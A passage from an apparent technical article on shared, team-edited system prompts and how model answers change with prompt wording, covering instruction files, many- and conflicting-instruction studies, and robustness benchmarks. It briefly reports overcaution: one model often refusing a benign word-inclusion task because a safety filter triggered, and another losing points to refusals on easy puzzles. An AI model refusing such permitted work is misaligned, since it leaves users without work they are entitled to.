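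An edit that harms one product is more likely to harm others, because many products use the same model for similar work. In the extreme case, an edit would have a 5% chance of harming all 30 products and a 95% chance of harming none. The average number of harmed products would be 1.5, the same as if the effects were independent, but failures would be rarer and much larger.

### What is known about teams

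Nobody knows how often these failures happen. Practitioners' accounts of them are anecdotes or scenarios rather than data. Pan's *The Shared-Prompt Flag Day* describes a plausible scenario in which three teams paste the same 18-line safety text into their prompts. A platform team moves the text into a central registry, thirty teams adopt it within a quarter, and two quarters later the security team needs a small change of wording. Arize's example of several colleagues editing one prompt is also a scenario.

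No published study appears to have directly measured how a model's behaviour changes when several teams edit its prompt. Researchers could do this by comparing how often a model gives wrong or inconsistent answers with prompts that one team maintains and with similar prompts that several teams edit. Existing research covers parts of the problem: how shared instruction files grow, whether they change what a model does, and how models handle numerous or contradictory instructions.

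### Instruction files in code repositories

The best-documented shared prompts are the instruction files for coding agents, which are programming assistants that carry out a task in many steps. Claude Code reads a team's project instructions from CLAUDE.md, and several other products read AGENTS.md.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them. Both files were in 2,388 repositories. In most of these, one file simply pointed to the other, but 598 repositories had two files with different content. Before Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026, a developer using it on one of these 598 projects would have worked under different instructions from a colleague using OpenAI's Codex. Zarzycki did not test how often the two texts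 contradicted each other.

The files also grow. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories to which coding agents had contributed. Developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files, depending on the product, in more than one commit. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every product. Of 100 later edits that the researchers labelled by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and 19 involved deletions.

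Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti examined around their first such rewrite, the files grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after.

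Apart from rewrites, the chance that someone would delete an instruction halved roughly every three commits. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and then don't dare remove it. If the chance of deletion keeps halving, the chances at all later commits add up to a finite amount, so some instructions stay for good. When developers add A instructions per commit and a share S of them is never deleted, the file grows in the long run by about

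A × S instructions per commit

Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of new instructions would stay until the next rewrite. Older instructions are deleted less often than newer ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if instructions were deleted mainly because they had gone out of date. But this evidence comes from file histories, so it doesn't directly show what the developers remembered.

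In the same study, developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is the closest thing to a measured team effect. Developers may remember the purpose of their own rules but not know the purpose of a colleague's. They may also leave each other's rules alone out of politeness. The figure does not measure whether the leftover rules made any agent behave worse.

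A colleague usually won't find the reason for a rule in the file itself. Zarzycki used language models to label the statements in a sample of files and found that 74.0% of the instructions gave no reason. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, a study of similar rules in AI-assisted code editors, reports a 2026 survey which found that 77.78% of developers changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition instead of revising an old rule.

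A team's prompt files can contain instructions that none of its members wrote, because coding agents and a few software packages also edit them. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the commits that changed the files carried the mark of a coding agent. In 44 projects, the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its functions might differ from what the model learned in training.

### Whether the files help

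A shared file might be worth maintaining if it made agents better at their work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, using 138 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each of four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once without a file, once with the developers' file and once with a model-generated file. Automated tests checked the resulting code.

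The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered the success rate by 2%, which could also be chance. But both kinds of file raised costs, the generated ones by 23% on average on these tasks and the developers' by up to 19%, because the agents searched more files and ran more tests.

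*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness across three Python repositories, but the experiment was too small to rule out effects below about 10 to 15 percentage points. Both studies measured whether the code worked. A file that makes an agent follow a team's naming rules could be useful even if the agent doesn't solve more tasks.

The agents generally followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap is probably because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it.

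Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, isolated the effect of an edit better by giving models the same request with the old and new versions of an instruction file. They studied skills like those that Claude Code loads, and wrote requests to which a newly added rule applied. Across 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the new rule raised the share of answers that complied with it by an average of 41 percentage points. One developer, for example, had added a rule to read a particular index file before saving a note. None of 80 answers named the file under the old version, and 43 did under the new one.

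When four agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, they kept only about half of the gain in taking the required action. Even so, one developer's added line can clearly change what a colleague's agent does, and Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that the change may not be an improvement.

### What models do with many instructions

Adding instructions can make a model less likely to follow all of them, even when they are compatible. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, a model would follow every instruction in a file of 39 in 68% of its answers. If another team added ten more, that would fall to 61%.

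It is a fair approximation to treat failures on different constraints as independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Vasileva varied the number of constraints in a request and found that failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated. The difficulty therefore came mostly from the number of constraints, rather than from particular pairs that clashed.

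In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Given all 500, even the best model included only 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others got steadily worse from the start, according to a review of the experiment in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). Models also missed words later in the list more often than earlier ones, most noticeably when given 150 to 200. In a shared prompt, models would be more likely to miss the rules of the team that comes last.

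Newer models do far better on this test. In May 2026 Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun in which current models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list to thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and often refused to answer because some combinations of words triggered a safety filter.

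A long shared prompt is therefore much less of a problem than it was in 2025, at least for simple requirements. But including a word is easier than following most business rules, because it is quick, a program can check it, and including one listed word doesn't stop the model from including another. A high average can also hide failures, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50.

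Models score lower on tests with more varied rules. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Eliav, who gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of where the rules were placed or how they were formatted. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Kutomanov notes that the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Nobody has rerun either test on the late-2026 models, as Arize did with the word test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to these tests.

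Kutomanov's October 2026 history of such tests does not mention a rerun. Kutomanov's measurement also used an older model, GPT-4o mini, which could apply 37 or 38 word-replacement rules at once before its accuracy fell below 95%.

### What models do with conflicting instructions

A model may not follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's message, although developers often assume it will. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 with 1,200 requests. In a typical request, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. The models met a constraint 75% to 91% of the time when it appeared alone. When two constraints conflicted, they followed only the system prompt's in 10% to 46% of answers, depending on the model.

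When the researchers labelled the two constraints and specified which one took precedence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20% to 77%. The models were also biased towards some constraints. All six favoured lowercase text over capitals, for instance, so which instruction they followed depended partly on what it asked for.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight later models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others an instruction's placement made no difference.

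Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, came closest to studying prompts shared by several teams. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions from an operator, a repository file, a user, a tool and a saved note. They then rearranged the same sentences and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. The table gives the range across models in each family, excluding replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

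| Model family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Operator's line at the start of the system prompt beats a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

The retailer's system prompt might contain both the legal team's ban on refund dates and the app team's request to give them. Any of these models would usually follow the instruction that came first. An engineer could therefore reverse the answer just by changing the order in which the software joins the files. Moving one of the instructions to a separate message could then change the answer again.

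Customers would seldom learn from a reply that the instructions conflicted. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Explicit priorities were not fully reliable. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by rank, reasoning before answering helped most of the Qwen models, but no model followed the ranking in as many as 95% of its usable replies, even with only two ranks.

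The instructions in these experiments were mostly single lines about formats, files and tools. Laddha and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude or Gemini, whose developers may have trained them differently. The results are a reason to test conflicting rules on the model in use, but they do not show which team's rule that model will follow.

### Finding contradictions before the model does

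A team can also look for contradictions in a prompt. Mason's Arbiter, the tool behind the analysis of Claude Code's prompt, labels each block of a prompt by subject and by whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs. Ordinary code then looks for exact repetition and unclear priority markers, which costs nothing. A language model compares pairs of blocks for less obvious problems, such as one block requiring what another forbids. A prompt of 56 blocks has 1,540 pairs, so labelling the subjects first helps narrow the search.

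*Imperative Interference* reports that Arbiter's broader search, in which several models read whole prompts, produced 152 findings across three companies' coding assistants. A person still has to check each finding, and many may be false alarms, as most were in the study of 243 open-source projects.

The retailer's larger difficulty is assembling each product's complete input, because a checker that reads only the app team's prompt cannot find conflicts between that prompt and the payments team's tool description.

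### Owners, versions and tests

The usual remedies come from how programmers share code. One named person or team owns the shared prompt and approves every change, as someone now does for Claude Code's system prompt. The owner publishes numbered versions, and each product stays on its current version until its team accepts the next. Every team that depends on the prompt supplies tests for its own product. The retailer's e-mail team would include a message from a gift recipient who has no order number, and the web team's fraud rule would fail that test before the rule reached any customer.

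Chakrabarti proposes recording the reason for each instruction in a comment that software removes before the model reads the prompt. In a simulation, one model maintained a prompt for another over 51 rounds. Without comments, the prompt ended up with 211% more instructions than the reference version; with comments, it had 1.4% more and worked equally well. The maintainers were models and the hidden requirements were simple, so the result may not hold when a company's staff maintain the prompt.

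Central control slows fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 30 teams supplies a test suite with a 2% chance of failing by accident. A harmless edit would then trigger at least one false alarm 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45), and someone would have to investigate. If the shared prompt misstates a customer's legal rights, the company can't wait for 30 approvals. It needs an emergency procedure that lets the owner release a correction first and run the remaining tests afterwards.

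Numbered versions also recreate some of the problems of separate copies. If the website uses version 8 and the e-mail assistant stays on version 5, customers again get different answers, although the company can now see why. A deadline for leaving old versions limits the gap between the versions in use, but it forces some teams to update when they would rather not.

Some differences between products should remain. An assistant on a telephone line needs shorter answers than one that writes e-mail, and the rules on returns vary between countries. A single text covering every case will fill up with exceptions that every product's model has to read. The retailer could instead keep facts such as the return period centrally and leave tone and procedure to the product teams. The teams would still need to agree who decides borderline matters such as refund dates, and then delete the overruled instruction,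 because the experiments on conflicting instructions give little reason to leave the choice to the model.

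## How far a change of wording alone moves results

People often edit a prompt without meaning to change its instructions, for example to correct spelling, turn a paragraph into a list or replace a clumsy sentence. In the 243 open-source projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, rephrasing, formatting, corrections and reordering made up about a third of all prompt edits. Whether a team can safely release such edits untested depends on how sensitive its model is to wording, and published estimates of that sensitivity differ enormously.

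The best-known figure comes from Sclar and colleagues, whose FormatSpread method varies only separators, capital letters and spacing. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues compared paraphrased instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that changing the paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found that larger models are also affected, with a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

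The 76-point gap was the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, not a typical one, and the models of that time are now obsolete. Researchers still disagree about how sensitive newer models are and how much of the effect came from the way the answers were scored.

### What Brittlebench changed

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks and measured how the scores changed. The main results in the 23 October version cover six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, are commercial, and the other six are open-weight Llama and Qwen models.

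The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words such as "of", runs of extra spaces, and split or joined words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the question. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o changed the words or the sentence structure, or rewrote the question freely.

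Some of these changes are much rougher than any edit someone would make to a system prompt. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error. The questions still almost always remained answerable. A model judge checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found that only five had lost essential information, for example because a split had broken up "greater than".

To separate hard questions from fragile ones, Romanou and colleagues gave each answer a value Y of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. They then divided the variance of Y, a measure of how much the values differ, into two parts:

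Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D is the question and P is its wording. The first term measures how much the average result varies between questions, and the second measures how much the result for a single question varies between wordings.

Suppose a model answers three questions, each in four wordings. It gets the first right in all four wordings, the second in two and the third in none. The average scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is about 0.167. Only the second question's scores vary with the wording. Their variance is 0.25, or about 0.083 when averaged over the three questions. The total variance is 0.25, so wording accounts for a third of it.

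In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in results for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares depend on which wording changes the researchers chose. A test that used only careful paraphrases would probably give much smaller shares.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

Without any changes, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-5 averaged 74.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change in each group. The 95% intervals, in brackets, reflect how much the loss varied between benchmarks.

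| Group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) |
| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) |
| Augmentation | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) |

Paraphrasing, the type of change closest to an editor's work, hardly affected Claude. It lowered the three Qwen models' scores by at most 1.2 points, and two of the Llama models did slightly better on the paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues caution that a model's paraphrases may be easier to understand than a person's, because models make the language more uniform.

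GPT-5 looks like an exception, though ten very different changes, from joining words together to adding a persona, lowered its score by oddly similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points each. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and Claude's by only 0.2. An unnoticed difference between the test runs could produce such a pattern, and the researchers cannot rule that out because they ran each condition only once.

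The smallest Llama model had the largest average decline in the main results, about 21%. Putting quotation marks around the question roughly halved Llama 3.1-8B's score, from 43.5% to 21.9%. A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any change of order, even two neighbours trading places. On average, adding spaces around punctuation changed the order only slightly more than one such swap would, while new lines and quotation marks changed it much more.

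Changes can also add up. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to Qwen3-8B's questions on one benchmark, some combinations lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the two changes affected the result. Asking Claude to reason step by step helped it answer more questions correctly, but reduced its average loss from three word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

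In a programming test, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had often understood the task, but it copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number". Direct copying like this is unlikely with a system prompt in ordinary prose, but it is more likely when a prompt contains an example for the model to imitate, because a typo in the example may reappear in the output.

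### How far these results apply to system prompts

Romanou and colleagues changed the test questions and kept the standing instructions fixed. Their results are therefore better evidence of how a model responds to variation in what users type than of what happens when a team rewrites a system prompt. A system prompt also usually contains many sentences, so rewording one changes a smaller part of the input than rewording a test question does.

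The single runs also affect the variance figures, because Brittlebench counts any random noise in the outputs as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the share of variance due to wording as an upper limit. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, which many testers do to save money but which may have made it less reliable than in normal use. Both commercial models have since had several successors.

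### How rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the request for an answer, and scored the results in two ways.

The first was the conventional method. For multiple-choice questions, a program often calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and picks the highest, without using the model's reply. Another common method searches the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a letter in brackets. Both can fail when a template leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently. For example, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on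 ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

The second method used a model judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and classified whether the two answers had the same meaning. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, to 90% across 12 templates. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 28 percentage points. Under the judge, it was 0.5 percentage points and the average accuracy was about 90%, so Gemma-2's replies were evidently mostly correct under every template.

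Better scoring also made rankings steadier. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Some comparisons therefore remained unreliable, though small differences in score can easily change the order of models of similar ability.

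There are alternatives to using a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes another method, *ParaEval*, which keeps probability-based scoring but tries several phrasings of each answer option. This narrowed the gaps between models' scores in English and Spanish, which suggests that part of those gaps came from how the options were phrased. Judges are also sensitive to wording, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that their verdicts agreed poorly when researchers reworded their instructions.

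Rigid scoring probably affected Brittlebench too. Its program accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model had put the letter inside a particular tag. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7% on questions padded with quotation marks. Random guessing would have scored considerably higher, so the program must have failed to read many of the model's replies. Scores on the unaltered questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also suggest a scoring problem. Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% in Brittlebench but 94.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). That paper used a subset of the problems and a different setup, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 29 points.

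These failures can still cause harm, because many deployed systems pass a model's output to another program, which can be as rigid as a benchmark's scorer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which a model given a reworded case still made the right diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is" where the instructions required "answer". A doctor would not mind, but software looking for the field "answer" would find nothing. Whether this kind of prompt sensitivity counts as an artefact therefore depends on whether a person or a program reads the output.

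### Stable averages can hide changed answers

Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. Across all six, 73% of the questions were either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, and for the other 27% the result depended on the template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
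|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues regard these as high rates of agreement and as further evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for a benchmark's average, which does not change if a new template turns 50 answers out of 1,000 from right to wrong and 50 others from wrong to right. But the customers who receive the 50 newly wrong answers are worse off, and a team that looks only at the average will not notice.

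The 27% also depends on the number of templates. If every answer had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result, about 27% of questions would show at least one departure in 12 attempts (1 − 0.974¹² ≈ 0.27). Rewording a prompt once should therefore change far fewer than 27% of results. Some of the departures may also be noise, because Hua and colleagues did not report how often the results changed when they repeated the same template.

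A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. GPT-4.1-mini has a consistency rate of 88% on SimpleQA, but Faghih and colleagues found that it answers only about 16% of the questions correctly, so most of its consistent results must be wrong.

Faghih and colleagues studied individual answers in more detail, using 13 models and four benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question and discarded versions that were too similar to the original or that failed two automatic checks of meaning. People compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged that 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning. Paraphrasing typically changed the models' average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points. But depending on the model and benchmark, the result under the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases for up to 23% of questions.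 Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results.

These maximum figures include switches between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual questions counted declining to answer as a separate result. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, but it was right on only 9.1% of the originals and on 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings. Changes to or from a correct answer can therefore explain at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points. In the remaining cases, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to give one. That still matters to users, since an assistant that admits ignorance does less harm than one that invents an answer.

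On GSM8K, all 13 models did worse on average across the paraphrases than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, whereas five of them did better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. If rewording changed scores only at random, some models should have gained on GSM8K as well. The paraphrases may have made the problems slightly harder, or the original problems may have been in the models' training data, since the benchmark dates from 2021. In the second case, the models would have done worse because the new wording was less familiar, and the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of rewording a company's own prompt.

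The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Brittlebench found its largest effects with damaged text, and for most models it found small effects when a question was paraphrased. Hua and colleagues found that rewording templates left averages stable but changed many individual answers. The evidence suggests that a clean rewording shifts the average by a few points at most, and usually less, because the larger number of individual answers that change partly cancel out.

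### Why equivalent wordings produce different answers

Each layer of a model turns its input into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Two wordings with the same meaning produce different hidden states. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) analyse mathematically how much that difference can alter the probability of the next token.

They use a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a known point from its slope at that point. If a road climbs 5 metres in every 100, a spot 200 metres further on should be about 10 metres higher, provided that the slope stays the same. For hidden states h₁ and h₂ and a possible next token y, the same reasoning gives approximately

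|log P(y | h₂) − log P(y | h₁)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₁)‖ × ‖h₂ − h₁‖

The left side is the change in the token's log probability. The right side is the steepness of the slope times the distance between the two hidden states. This product is an upper limit, which the change reaches only if the move from h₁ to h₂ goes straight up or down the slope. A move across the slope would not change the probability.

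The language models moved equivalent wordings further apart as they processed them. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler along the way, but not by enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. By contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison drew pictures of the same kind of object closer together for most of its layers.

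A high limit on the change doesn't mean that a large change occurs, so Liu and Chu intervened directly. While a model processed one wording, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state it had produced for the other wording. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the wordings was 2.49 without the intervention, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two.

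This supports the idea that the distance between hidden states causes the difference in output, although copying one prompt's state into another is almost certain to make the results more alike. It also doesn't explain why the hidden states for equivalent wordings drift apart in the model. The formula is most accurate when two hidden states are close together, but the study's main finding is that they drift apart. Liu and Chu tested only models with up to four billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

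Liu and Chu's measurements fit the results of Brittlebench. In most cases, typos moved the model's hidden state further than formatting errors did, and paraphrases moved it least. Their explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most of the tokens intact.

A new wording changes a model's answer only if it shifts the probabilities enough to change the chosen token, so the same edit can change borderline answers and leave clear ones alone. This helps explain why averages hold steady while some answers change. Suppose a model must choose between "yes" and "no", and a new wording lowers the natural log of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 0.5. If "yes" had a probability of 95%, it falls to about 92% and remains the answer. If it had 52%, it falls to about 40%, and the model switches to "no".

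### When a rewording changes the request

All these experiments assume that the new wording means the same as the old. For a benchmark, Romanou and colleagues could require that the correct answer stay the same and that nothing needed to find it be lost. A system prompt has no answer key for every future conversation, so its editors have to judge whether a new wording keeps the meaning.

Suppose a retailer's prompt allows returns "within 30 days of delivery" and someone tidies this into "up to 30 days after purchase". The edit shortens the return period, even though it looks like a rephrasing. A customer whose laptop took a week to arrive now has a week less to return it. An assistant that refuses the return on the 35th day after purchase is following its new instructions correctly. The edit is at fault, and a model less sensitive to wording would only have made the mistake harder to notice.

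Research on wording does not always separate rewording an instruction from changing what it asks for. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked each to pick the 20 most likely to differ genuinely between two types of tissue sample. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature zero and gave nearly identical lists every time. Between two versions of the prompt, however, GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 of 20 genes, Claude's shared all 20, and Gemini's shared only three.

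A team that runs its prompt ten times and gets the same answer each time has learned that the output varies little between runs, but not whether another wording would give the same answer.

The two prompts behind the second result contain different instructions, although Riasat presents the result as sensitivity to minor changes of wording and acknowledges that the prompts differ in emphasis. Under the first prompt, the model should consider both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence for it. Under the second, it should rank mainly by size and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst could well produce two different lists, so Gemini's response may have been correct. Claude's perfect consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because with a prompt almost identical to the first, its list shared no genes with the statistical reference list,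 while Gemini's matched it exactly.

Models can also react too little when a small edit changes the meaning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model had either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking an altered detail, or accepted a false premise. A model could similarly overlook a change to one important word in a familiar-looking instruction.

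### Close variants and the newest models

Kelly and colleagues published the most recent evidence in November 2026. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The variants are meant to keep the same logic and difficulty, but some have a different correct answer from the original, so those are not pure rewordings.

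The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, without a system prompt. They used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries across a family.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
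| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Much of the drop in the last column occurs because a family gives a model four times as many chances to fail as a single question does. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or about 77%, of the families. It passed 80.5%, only slightly more, so success on one question gave little assurance of success on closely related questions. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly all six times.

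The failures were partly systematic. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models rarely failed the other three. Something about that variant made it harder for models in general, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched the others.

These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and rewording a text prompt would not normally cause such errors. On text-only families, the nine best models passed between 83% and 97%. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals, which lost it 4.4 points in the last column.

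Reasoning effort made a large difference to some models. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1% of the families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. Most of that gain came from mathematics and symbol manipulation. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points. This makes it harder to generalise from the GPT-5 results in Brittlebench, since nobody knows how much of that model's sensitivity would have remained at higher effort.

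### Training models to ignore wording

A company that trains its own model can try to remove sensitivity to wording during training. The simplest approach is to train the model on several wordings of each example. Sadrieh tested this and several more complex methods on four models from two families.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would improve the model's answer to that example. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same material produced gradients in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these gradients, and about a fifth of their total size cancelled out.

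Sadrieh's remedy is based on techniques for merging separately trained models. One version, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the most support and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings would move a parameter by +3, +2 and −2, the ordinary average is +1, but Prompt-TIES would ignore the −2 and move the parameter by +2.5. A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate before choosing a direction.

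When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters in this way, the variation in its results on individual examples fell by almost half, with little loss of overall accuracy. Simply training on more wordings raised average accuracy the most but did not reliably make individual answers steadier. The benefits of two established methods did not carry over from the training material to new tasks. One penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to equivalent wordings. The other pulls the model's hidden states for those wordings closer together, an approach that follows from Liu and Chu's account.

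The thesis also shows why a search for the perfect wording is unlikely to succeed. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and example. A wording that helped with one question hurt another, and the same wording was rarely the best or worst for every question. A team that chooses the wording with the highest average score may still find that a different one works better for many of its customers.

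*Hallucination-R1* (2026) looks for paraphrases that expose unstable factual answers, so that later training can concentrate on a model's weak points. Most training methods instead choose paraphrases for their variety or their closeness to the original meaning.

Developers who rent a model from a provider usually cannot retrain it like this. They can instead ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. When Faghih and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the model averaged 89.7% across the wordings, and a majority vote raised this to 93.6%. But the original wording alone had scored 94.0%, and every additional wording means another request to pay for. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers or categories better than written replies to customers.

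## Testing a prompt edit before release

A team can find out what a prompt edit did by running the old and new versions on the same test cases. Commey's experiment on generic prompt rules is a useful example because it is small enough to check by hand and contains one very large effect alongside many differences that could be due to chance.

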